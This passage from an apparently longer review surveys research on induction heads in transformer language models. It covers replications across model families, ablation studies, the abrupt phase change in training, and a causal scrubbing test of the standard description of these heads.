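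The other replication came from Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, who searched two public model families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He used the behavioural definition, but his text was a long passage from Harry Potter with the first paragraph repeated. He found candidate induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward. In one head of the largest GPT-2 model, almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it in the original.

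Ordinary prose is a weaker test than random tokens, though a preference for plausible words is unlikely to produce a whole paragraph of exact matches. Lieberum reproduced the attention pattern and a direct contribution to the right prediction in models that neither Anthropic nor Redwood had trained. He did not trace the circuit or remove the heads, and he called them only "potential induction heads".

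### The attention pattern in other models

In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) looked for induction heads in eight small open models: three from the GPT-2 family, two from Meta's OPT family and three from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The highest prefix-matching score in each model was between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head, so every model had at least one head that attended very strongly to the predicted place. The paper is mainly about how language models compare with the brain's systems for reading and writing, and Saldaña Ulloa presents the finding as confirmation of an established result.

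The pattern also extends to speech. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, studied SpiritLM, which reads and writes a mixture of text tokens and speech tokens. Each speech token represents 25 milliseconds of audio. They scored every head separately on text and on speech, and found similar heads whether they used random sequences or real prompts. Of the 50 heads that scored highest on speech, 25 were also among the top 50 for text.

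SpiritLM is not an independent case, however. Its developers trained a text model, Llama-2-7B, further on speech and text, so SpiritLM may have inherited its induction heads. Llama-2-7B scores higher on random text than SpiritLM. The study shows that heads with this pattern can work on a new kind of token, but not that a speech model would develop them from scratch.

The heads appear at different depths in different models. In Anthropic's small attention-only models they formed in the last layer, but in its 24-layer and 40-layer models Olsson and colleagues found most of them in the first half of the network.

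### The circuit in larger models

Evidence for the circuit is harder to obtain in models with MLPs. The most direct comes from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, who extended the composition measure of Elhage and colleagues to every pair of components in a model. If *W* is the matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream and *R* is the matrix with which a later one reads from it, the measure is

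*C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)*

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *C* is large when the later component reads strongly from the directions in which the earlier one writes. If the two were randomly oriented, *C²* would average exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the residual stream, so there is a precise chance level for comparison.

Wang calculated this for GPT-2 small without choosing a behaviour to explain, and separately identified the model's five strongest induction heads by the usual behavioural test. All five had their strongest K-composition with the same earlier head, a previous-token head in an early layer. An algorithm that groups strongly connected heads also put all five in one community of 30 heads, regardless of the random seed. The 2021 account predicts this wiring, and here it appears in a different company's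 model, which has MLPs. The result also suggests that K-composition matters in GPT-2, where Olsson and colleagues had reported pointer arithmetic. But *C* shows only which components could communicate, not what they send or how much they use the connection on a given text.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether circuits survive continued training. They followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. Their most detailed case was a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* had analysed in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Induction heads help detect that "John" has occurred before. Other heads use this information to steer the name mover heads away from "John", so that they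 copy "Mary" to the output.

To test whether a model still used this algorithm, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the information passing along chosen connections with information from a different input. For each step, they divided the effect of disrupting the relevant heads by the effect of disrupting everything that could feed into that step. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the ratios were generally over 50% and stayed stable once the circuit had formed. For the last step, they were over 70%.

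Individual heads still changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main "successor head", which continues sequences such as days of the week, lost that function while a head in another layer gained it.

The heads that Tigges and colleagues describe changing roles were not induction heads, so the study supports the persistence of the induction circuit only indirectly, by showing that a larger algorithm kept using induction heads as one of its parts. The larger models detected repeated names with both induction heads and "duplicate-token heads", while the 160-million-parameter model did without the latter. Tigges and colleagues also caution that they studied a single model family and that harder tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms.

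### What happens when researchers remove the heads

Saldaña Ulloa removed the highest-scoring induction head from each of the eight models by setting its output to zero, and measured the change on an artificial copying task. For comparison, he removed 24 random heads one at a time, and also the whole MLP in the induction head's layer. A positive change in the table means worse copying. The last column shows how many standard deviations the induction head's effect was above the average for the random heads.

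| Model | Highest prefix-matching score | Change without the head | Change without the MLP | Standard deviations above random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.935 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.964 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
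| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

The attention pattern is nearly the same in all eight models, but the causal effect varies and is statistically significant only in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each of these has *p* = 0.04, the lowest value possible in a comparison with 24 heads. Eight tests at that level would produce about 0.3 false positives on average, so chance is a poor explanation for three significant results.

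Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. In Pythia-410M, removing the head changes the copying score by less than 1%. In Pythia-70M the change is about 12%, but removing random heads from that model also does a lot of damage.

Removing the MLP did more harm than removing the head in five of the eight models. The induction head is therefore not the only part that matters, but this doesn't show that the MLP performs induction, because an MLP is much larger than one head and later layers may depend on it for many other purposes. Saldaña Ulloa claims only that induction circuits contribute causally to copying. The damage from removing the head can be specific, since in Pythia-160M it left the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings intact.

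One reason for the weak results in GPT-2 may be that other heads can do the same work. Wang tested this by removing groups of heads, replacing each head's output with its average. The test text was 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the measure of copying was

*G = (mean loss on the first copy) − (mean loss on the second copy)*

In GPT-2 small, removing one head had no harmful effect in Saldaña Ulloa's test, but removing the top five induction heads reduced *G* by 60.8%. Removing all 30 heads in their community reduced it by 94.7%, while removing random sets of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. In GPT-2 medium, removing the top five reduced *G* by only 4.7%, but removing their community of 47 heads reduced it by 93.4%. In GPT-2 large, the reductions were 3.6% and 108.5%. (A reduction above 100% means that the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.) However,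 the GPT-2 large community contained 184 heads, and removing comparable random sets reduced *G* by over 20%.

In the larger GPT-2 models, the heads that score highest on the standard test are barely needed for the behaviour the test defines. The communities include both possible substitutes for the induction heads and heads that prepare information for them, so these figures do not measure the share of copying done by induction heads.

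Two of Wang's other results are less informative than they first appear. In GPT-Neo, removing the top five heads destroyed 63.7% of *G*, but removing 32 heads chosen largely at random from the same layers as the community destroyed 97.1%, so copying in that model is easy to disrupt. Wang also deleted two dimensions of the residual stream in six models and destroyed 82% to 96% of *G*. In the Pythia models, however, this did too much general damage to isolate induction, because it raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 8 nats, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 3,000.

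Pouw and colleagues tested a more practical ability by giving SpiritLM examples of written sentences with matching speech and having it speak a new sentence. Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech greatly reduced its accuracy. Removing only the 25 that were specific to speech lowered it by a similar amount, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Removing the 50 heads that attended most to non-matching tokens slightly improved performance. Because they selected the heads by attention alone, their results reproduce the attention pattern and a causal effect but don't establish the circuit.

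The effect also appears in transformers with unusual architectures. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with models that gain layers during training and models that run some layers repeatedly. When the researchers removed a large enough share of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more of their ability to use context than the ordinary model did. Yin and Steinhardt used ablations in 12 models to address the separate question of how much in-context learning depends on these heads.

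### Evidence from separate training runs

Finding induction heads in many models is weaker evidence of replication if the models share a training history. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models but trained each only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. They also trained one set of small models on a second dataset, of books only, and induction heads formed there too. But for any one model, they could not tell how much the result depended on its random starting weights or the order of its data. The standard Pythia models have a similar limitation, since EleutherAI trained all sizes on the same data in the same order.

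Researchers can test whether a finding replicates across training runs by retraining the same model with a different random seed, the number that determines its starting weights and often the order of its data. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 Pythia runs with different data orders, bringing the total to 10 seeds at each of five model sizes.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies previous-token heads in models of four sizes, with nine seeds per size. Trott calculated each head's average attention from each token to the one before it, on English stories. The strongest head in each model developed in nearly the same way whatever the seed. The average correlation between the training curves of two runs was 0.99 at the same size and 0.95 across sizes. The head's location varied more. At the smallest size, for example, it formed in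 layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others.

These 36 runs are good evidence that the attention pattern of one half of the circuit does not depend on a lucky seed. Trott did not test what these heads contribute to predictions, or whether induction heads use their output. He also asks what could make circuits in two models "the same". A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model need not do the same job as head 3 in another. Trott suggests comparing circuits by their function, timing of development, depth in the network, connections to other components and arrangement in the space of possible weights. He considers induction heads promising on the first four criteria.

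Direct evidence about induction heads comes from smaller experiments. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports on retrained versions of a two-layer transformer. Every run produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head. Two runs had one of each, and two had two of each, so the number of each type depends on the seed even in a model this small.

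In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), researchers trained a small model on an artificial labelling task with five seeds, which gave them 40 second-layer heads. They then tested each head alone by removing all the other second-layer heads. Heads with stronger induction patterns gave higher accuracy and lower loss. In this setting, the attention pattern predicted the causal effect across seeds, unlike in the larger GPT-2 models.

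*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and text length, and found that the point at which induction heads formed varied little between seeds.

### Models that copy by other means

Some language models have no attention heads, so the attention pattern can't replicate in them, although the algorithm might. Mamba, the best-studied example, is a state-space model. It processes one token at a time and updates a running summary, called a state, instead of attending to earlier positions. It also has a short convolution, which combines the vectors of the last four tokens.

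*Towards Universality* (2024) uses path patching to trace induction in a Mamba model. In the "Dursley" example, the short convolution combines "urs" and "ley" and stores the pair in the state of one layer. When "urs" occurs again, the model retrieves "ley" from that state. The convolution replaces the previous-token head, and retrieval from the state replaces the induction head's attention. The model stores the pair one token late, at the position after "ley", although the convolution at "ley" already has access to both tokens. The researchers could not explain this delay, and their comparison with transformers is qualitative.

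*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a recall task, in which the model sees a list of pairs and must complete one of them. Transformers and a model called Based solved the task fully, by induction. Mamba came close, and it too relied on its short convolutions. On a related task, Mamba could learn a form of induction closer to that of transformers when the researchers removed these convolutions. Two other state-space models, H3 and Hyena, failed at recall, so a language model does not acquire the algorithm automatically. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) finds that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges.

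Induction heads can also be less common in a transformer that has another way to copy from the context. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes transformers with a built-in copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens, the versions with 1.7 billion parameters had 4 heads with induction scores above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size, yet they copied better. Training seems to favour some means of copying from context, and induction heads are the usual means in an ordinary transformer.

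### How far the replications go

The attention pattern has replicated very well. Researchers at several institutions have found it in most of the open model families they have tried, and it recurs across seeds in small models. Larger models rarely have multiple training runs to compare, so the evidence for them comes from different models.

Researchers have replicated the full circuit in small attention-only transformers and its wiring in GPT-2 small. For most larger models, they infer the circuit from the attention pattern. That inference is reasonable but unproven, especially since pointer arithmetic produces the same pattern. The Mamba results are stronger evidence for the algorithm than for the circuit, because Mamba has different components.

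Induction heads causally affect copying, but the effect varies too much between models for anyone to predict it from a head's score. It is clearest in small models and when researchers remove many heads together.

Most of this work applies an existing test to another model. In Kuhn's terms, this is closer to conjugating *laudo* on the pattern of *amo* than to Huygens's treatment of the pendulum. The Mamba studies are closer to Huygens's work because the researchers had to work out what could serve as a previous-token head in a network without attention heads.

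## The abrupt formation of induction heads during training

Olsson and colleagues measured checkpoints from throughout training and found that induction heads appear within a short period early on, together with several other changes in the model. They called this period the phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

### What happens in the phase change

Olsson and colleagues placed the phase change between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through a large model's training. The token-loss difference rises from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in that period and stays there for the rest of training. Before the phase change, the loss mostly stops improving after the first 50 tokens of a text, whereas after the phase change it keeps improving beyond that point.

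Heads with high prefix-matching scores appear in the same period. The training loss also has a bump, where it falls faster than just before or after, while everywhere else the curve steadily flattens. The loss averages over so many tokens that a new skill such as arithmetic would hardly affect it, so a visible bump means a great many predictions changed.

Olsson and colleagues also tracked how the models' predictions changed during training. They chose 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every snapshot's loss on each token, so that each snapshot became a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. They then projected the points onto the two directions in which the snapshots varied most, which turned each model's training into a path on a plane. The paths turned sharply during the phase change.

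One-layer models were the exception. They formed no induction heads, their token-loss difference stayed small, and neither the bump nor the turn appeared.

In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, most of the large changes in a model's predictions were on repeated text. The model became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions. The new mistake is stronger evidence of induction, because many kinds of improvement would help a model predict "Dursleys", while getting "Mrs Potter" wrong is a specific error expected from induction.

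An abrupt change in the training settings might also cause an abrupt change in a model, but Olsson and colleagues found no setting that explained this one. In their small models, the phase change came somewhat earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and they did not reduce the weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) until about 5 billion. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was a less clear case because it rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlapped with the start of the phase change.

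### The smeared-key experiment

All this evidence comes from watching models train. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that removing a head from a trained model can show that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the formation of the circuit gave the model the ability. To test whether it did, researchers have to interfere with the circuit's formation.

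Olsson and colleagues did so by changing the architecture. In their "smeared-key" models, the key at each position is a mixture of the usual key and the key from the position before:

*k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁*

Each head has its own number *α*, which it learns in training, and the function *σ* converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The attention score becomes

*qᵢ · k′ⱼ = σ(α) qᵢ · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) qᵢ · kⱼ₋₁*

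where *qᵢ* is the query at the current position. If *σ(α)* is close to 0, the head scores each position almost entirely by the token before it. In the text "red 4 blue 7 red", the score of "4" then depends on the first "red" and the score of "7" depends on "blue". The head can therefore attend to "4" and copy it without any help from a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction.

If induction heads were the main cause of the jump in the token-loss difference, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several important causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

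The results matched the first prediction. One-layer models gained the ability they normally lack, and two-layer models gained it earlier than otherwise identical models with ordinary keys. The paper states that this also holds for larger models, but presents smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* explains that one-layer models lack induction heads because their keys contain no information about the preceding token. The experiment is good evidence that this is the obstacle, rather than some other disadvantage of having a single layer. It is weaker evidence that induction heads alone produce the improvement, because smeared keys let every head use the preceding token, and a head could use it for something else, such as recognising two-word phrases.

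Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large improvement in in-context learning. They rated the experiment as medium-strength evidence about small models and weak evidence about large ones, which might have further mechanisms. The experiment also can't rule out that a model replaces one mechanism with another later in training.

### Cautions about the evidence

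Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in dozens of models by chance, but they could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change might be when a model learns to make heads in different layers work together. That would allow induction heads to form, along with any other mechanism that needs two heads in sequence. Large models have more heads and so more room for these other mechanisms, which together could contribute more than induction heads do.

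The coincidence is also measured less precisely in large models. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model, about one every 50 million tokens. For each large model they had only 14 or 15, at intervals that doubled each time. In the models with up to 16 layers, the snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, and only one of these is between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two changes that happened a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous.

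A third difficulty is that the token-loss difference ends up at about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this mysterious, since one would expect larger models to make better use of context. Comparing tokens other than the 50th and 500th gave much the same result, so that choice doesn't explain the pattern. Large models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, models of all sizes improve by similar amounts.

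Suppose that a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 nats between the two positions, and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both have a token-loss difference of 0.4, but the large model has already made the easy predictions by the 50th token, so its later improvement probably requires more than copying. The same applies to a single model as it trains, because its loss at the 50th token keeps falling. The difference can therefore stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes. The researchers acknowledged that their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is better for the phase change than for the end of training.

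### Parts that are useless alone

Researchers had usually attributed the suddenness to the circuit's two-head structure, in which neither head reduces the loss much without the other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reports an experimental test of this idea in two-layer attention-only models.

Each training sequence showed the model two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another example of one of the two characters, which the model had to label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The model first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave it an accuracy of 50%, and it made no further progress for some time. Then its accuracy suddenly rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

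To find out which parts had delayed the induction head's formation, the researchers trained new models with part of the computation supplied in its ideal form from the start, a method they called clamping. If the remaining parts still improved suddenly, some of them must depend on each other. When the researchers supplied the whole first-layer step, the sudden fall in the loss took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except copying, the loss fell smoothly from the beginning. They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label.

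A small calculation shows why this produces a jump. Let *a*, *b* and *c* measure how well the model has learned each part, with 1 as the ideal value, and suppose that the loss depends on their product:

*L = ½ (1 − abc)²*

Ordinary training changes *a* at a rate proportional to

*(1 − abc) bc*

If all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If all three are 0.5, it is about 0.22, so each part speeds up the others as it improves. But if *b* and *c* are already 1 and *a* is 0.1, the rate is 0.9 at once, and it declines smoothly as *a* approaches 1. (The paper uses vectors instead of single numbers, with the same result.)

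Of the three parts, copying was the surprising one, because earlier explanations had focused on how the head finds the right token and treated copying as easy. The experiments showed that either matching or copying can cause a delay. Training on more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, while using a larger set of labels slowed copying but not matching. The researchers suggest that a large vocabulary might likewise delay the formation of induction heads in language models.

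The researchers also asked why so many heads in the second layer learned induction. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, since the others could do the task together. When they left only one second-layer head working throughout training, every head they tried eventually learned the task, but later than the full model did. The extra heads therefore sped up learning, and in the trained model they could compensate for a removed head. This may be one source of the redundancy that makes single-head ablations so uninformative in GPT-2.

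### Simpler solutions that come first

A model may also be slow to learn induction because it has found an easier strategy. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. Each sequence had its own probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the symbols so far.

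Consider the sequence

a b a b a c a

A model that only counts symbols would give "a" a probability of 4/7. A better model uses the symbols that have followed "a" so far, "b" twice and "c" once, to give "b" a probability of 2/3. An induction head can do this by attending equally to all three continuations.

The transformers went through these solutions in order, first treating all symbols as equally likely, then predicting from the symbol counts, and then switching rapidly to counting continuations. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution delays the better one. On this account, the model is already using its context in a cruder way during the plateau before the jump, so the plateau is not just the time it takes for the parts of the circuit to fit together.

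In-context learning can also develop in several phases rather than a single jump. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, changed the copying task so that the answer no longer appeared in the context and the model had to infer a task from examples. The model formed a different circuit in each phase.

### The amount of data

Most language models, including those Olsson and colleagues studied, are trained on each text only once. More training therefore always means more data, so it is unclear whether an induction head forms late because the optimiser takes many steps to reach it or because training favours it only after enough examples.

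In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) developed a theory of the second possibility. They analysed a one-layer network trained to copy the previous token at every position, which is the previous-token head's half of induction. Their Bayesian method calculates which attention pattern is most probable given a preference for small weights and a certain number of training sequences, so it does not describe how an optimiser would reach that pattern.

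The calculation reduces to a competition between attending equally to all positions and attending only to the previous one. With little data, equal attention is the most probable pattern. As the data increase, a second peak of probability grows around the copying pattern, and at a critical amount the two peaks are equally high. The most probable pattern then jumps from one to the other without passing through the patterns in between. In one set of experiments this happened at about 300 training sequences, and networks trained in the ordinary way jumped at nearly the same point. For sequences of *L* tokens, the critical number grows roughly in proportion to

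*L (ln L)²*

Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, as when ice melts. But Lavie and colleagues found this jump only in networks with the usual softmax. In a simplified "linear" version of attention, the network first learned to attend equally to all positions and then shifted gradually towards the previous position. They argue that the difference matters for forecasting what models will be able to do, because a first-order transition happens without warning.

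The theory does not yet cover induction heads. It describes a one-layer network trained on sequences of random tokens with the correct copy as its target, whereas a language model learns to copy only because copying helps it predict. The jump in the previous-token head also cannot fully explain the sudden drop in loss. In the handwriting experiments, researchers gave a first-layer head perfect attention to the previous token from the start, and the loss still fell suddenly, in much the same way.

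Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the effect of dataset size from that of training time. They trained small versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on fixed datasets of different sizes and took the best checkpoint from each run. Heads that track grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, were absent from models trained on small datasets and appeared sharply over a certain range of sizes. In a simplified model that can be solved mathematically, this kind of specialisation is a true phase transition that occurs as the amount of data increases. These are not induction heads, but the result makes it more plausible that part of the abruptness in training comes from the data and not from the optimiser.

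### Predicting when the heads form

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the timing. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on web text with different batch sizes, meaning the number of sequences the model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and with sequences of different lengths. They recorded when the highest prefix-matching score began to climb. For batches of *B* sequences, each *C* tokens long, the number of training tokens at that point was approximately

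*N = 574,000 × B⁰·⁶³ × C⁰·³⁸*

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for example, *N* is about 46 million. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With larger batches, the heads form after fewer training steps but more tokens, because each step uses more text.

The formula works less well for the models in which researchers first saw the phase change. Olsson and colleagues' small models processed about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens at a time, which gives an *N* of about 0.4 billion, but the phase change began at about 1 billion. Part of the gap may come from how the start is defined, since the formula gives the time when the score starts to rise. The sequences were also longer than any used to derive the formula, and the slow increase in the learning rate may have made the heads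 form later. The formula therefore summarizes one way of training models well, but the constant 574,000 is probably not universal.

The same researchers asked how much repetition a text must contain for induction heads to form at all. They described repetition by two numbers. The frequency *f* is the proportion of tokens that repeat an earlier token, as the second A does in "A B … A". The reliability *r* is the probability that B then follows again. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two, and found that the strongest head reached a prefix-matching score of about 0.5 when

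*r = 0.156 f⁻⁰·³⁷⁸*

If one token in ten repeats an earlier one, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. The figure rises to about 89% if only one token in a hundred is a repeat. Reliability matters more than frequency, presumably because copying doesn't improve predictions when continuations are unpredictable, even if repeats are frequent. In ordinary text, more repetition made the heads strengthen faster once they had begun to form but had no clear effect on when they began.

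Earlier formation isn't always better for the model. As the batch size increased, induction heads formed after fewer weight updates, but the final loss improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

### Three larger models compared

It is harder to establish whether the timing transfers to larger and more recent models, because outside researchers depend on the checkpoints that the companies training them release. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models that use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different collections of text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total.

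Xu counted a head as an induction head if its attention to the predicted token was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. The table shows when each model first had three such heads.

| Model | Earliest available checkpoint (tokens) | First examined checkpoint with three induction heads (tokens) | Share of total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 2% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 0.8% |
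| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion | 0.4% |

These figures are upper limits on the time of formation, and some are probably far too high. OLMoE already had its induction heads at the earliest public checkpoint. The Pythia checkpoints used for these figures jump from 1.1 billion tokens to 6 billion, but in a separate check of the measurement, Xu found a Pythia head well above the threshold at 2.1 billion. The first strong head therefore formed between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, not long after the 0.8 billion at which the GPT-2 formula predicts scores will begin to rise.

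Only OLMo seems to show a real delay, since it had fewer than three induction heads at both 2 and 10 billion tokens. But it has only three at the end of training, so a threshold of three is stricter for OLMo than for the other models. Each model also comes from a single training run. The comparison supports the general claim that induction heads form very early in different architectures, but it doesn't show that they form after the same number of tokens or that the architecture causes the differences.

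Xu also compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text regardless of its content. Half of all heads in OLMo had become sinks by 264 billion tokens, and half of those in OLMoE by 419 billion, long after induction heads had formed. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints. Attention patterns therefore change sharply more than once during training, and the change that Olsson and colleagues described is among the earliest.

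The phase change gives a model the ability to perform induction, but the heads that carry it out can change later in training. The heads that first passed Xu's test and those that passed it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads attended to the predicted token at 165 and 156 times the baseline, but by the end these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Tigges and colleagues had found that other kinds of heads in Pythia changed roles while the algorithm persisted, and the same appears to be true of induction heads.

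Xu removed the former induction heads to see whether they still mattered. In Pythia, they had turned into attention sinks, and removing them at the end of training did not harm copying. One of OLMoE's two formerly leading induction heads had instead become a duplicate-token head, which attends to the earlier copy of the current token. Removing it lowered accuracy on the copying test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss given that the intact model was right only 4% to 5% of the time. Removing another OLMoE head, which had always attended to duplicates and had never been an induction head, lowered accuracy by about as much.

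A duplicate-token head has no obvious role in the usual circuit. Pointer arithmetic begins with one, but OLMoE's rotary attention should prevent heads from copying positions in that way. How these heads contribute is an open question, and a researcher relying on the standard attention test would miss them.

### The puzzles that followed

The phase change produced puzzles in Kuhn's sense. If induction heads form at a definite time, there must be facts about what determines that time and how much repetition the heads need, just as there was a strength of gravity for Cavendish to measure. Anyone with the checkpoints and the prefix-matching score could look for these facts and check a proposed answer.

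*Mechanistic Data Attribution* investigated which training texts produce induction heads. It used influence functions, a statistical approximation, to estimate how much each text seen while a head was forming contributed to the head's behaviour. The most influential 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these texts were highly repetitive, such as computer code, LaTeX documents and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

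The researchers then retrained Pythia models of up to 160 million parameters to check the estimates. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made induction heads form later or more weakly, and including those texts twice made them form sooner. Leaving out or repeating the same number of random texts made little difference. The researchers also used patterns from the smallest model's influential texts to create artificial training data, which sped up formation in larger models.

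No particular batch of text sets off the phase change. The influential texts were spread evenly through the period, and the models' final scores were similar whether the researchers removed those texts or repeated them. Induction scores rose noticeably even when the model learned from only a random 5% of the texts. The abruptness therefore has to come from how the model learns or from the total amount of text it has processed, not from a sudden change in the training text.

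The 2022 result supplied the question for all this work and usually the measurement, but less of the method. Clamping, influence functions and the Bayesian calculation came from elsewhere, and researchers had to adapt them to attention heads. This is still compatible with normal science, in which people often build new instruments to answer questions that an exemplar has raised. Much of the work also came from outside Anthropic, including groups at Georgetown University, University College London and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, which supports the case for treating the result as an exemplar.

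These tools are less suited to explaining why the token-loss difference is constant. A prefix-matching score can show when a head forms, but not how much of a model's improvement over a long text depends on that head.

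## What causal scrubbing showed about the standard description

Elhage and colleagues derived the standard description of an induction head from two-layer attention-only models, so it ought to work best in such models. In 2022, Redwood Research tested it on one and found that it accounted for only about a third of what the induction heads contributed. The researchers then corrected the description until it accounted for most of the rest. People have since disagreed about whether the result counts against the original explanation or completes it.

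### How the test works

Ablating a head shows whether the head matters, but the standard description also covers where an induction head gets its information. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a way to test all parts of an explanation together. Any explanation of a behaviour implies that many things inside the network are irrelevant to that behaviour. Causal scrubbing changes all of these things at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

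Redwood's own illustration is a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher would do the following:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the input.
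2. At each part that has a meaning under the hypothesis, substitute the part's activation on another random input for which that meaning has the same value. Part A can take its activation from the input (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. At each part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, substitute its activation on any random input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the average loss with that of the intact network.

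If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay the same. When one part of the network feeds several later parts, the researcher can treat each route separately. The researcher can therefore hypothesize that a previous-token head matters for an induction head's keys but not for what the induction head copies.

For induction heads, Redwood's researchers needed only the substitutions in step 3. They paired each text with another random text and used the second to compute everything irrelevant under the hypothesis. Their hypotheses therefore specify which components and positions supply the information, but not what the heads do with it. Even a perfect score would not prove that the heads match identical tokens, though a poor score does show that the description leaves something out.

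### The standard description scores 35%

The model had two layers with 8 heads each. The researchers looked at attention patterns on phrases such as "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and identified two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first.

They tested the model only after tokens where induction tends to be useful. To find these tokens, they compared two simple ways of predicting the next token. One used only how often token B follows token A in general. The other adjusted this for what had already happened in the same text:

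*log-odds of B = general log-odds of B after A + β(m − n)*

Here *m* is the number of earlier A's that B followed, *n* is the number of other earlier A's, and *β* sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, if B follows A 1% of the time in general but has followed both earlier A's in this text, a *β* of 2 raises its probability to about 36%. The researchers kept each token A for which the adjustment improved predictions of the next token on average. They did not check whether induction would give the right answer at individual occurrences of A, so the heads' performance also depended on when they applied it.

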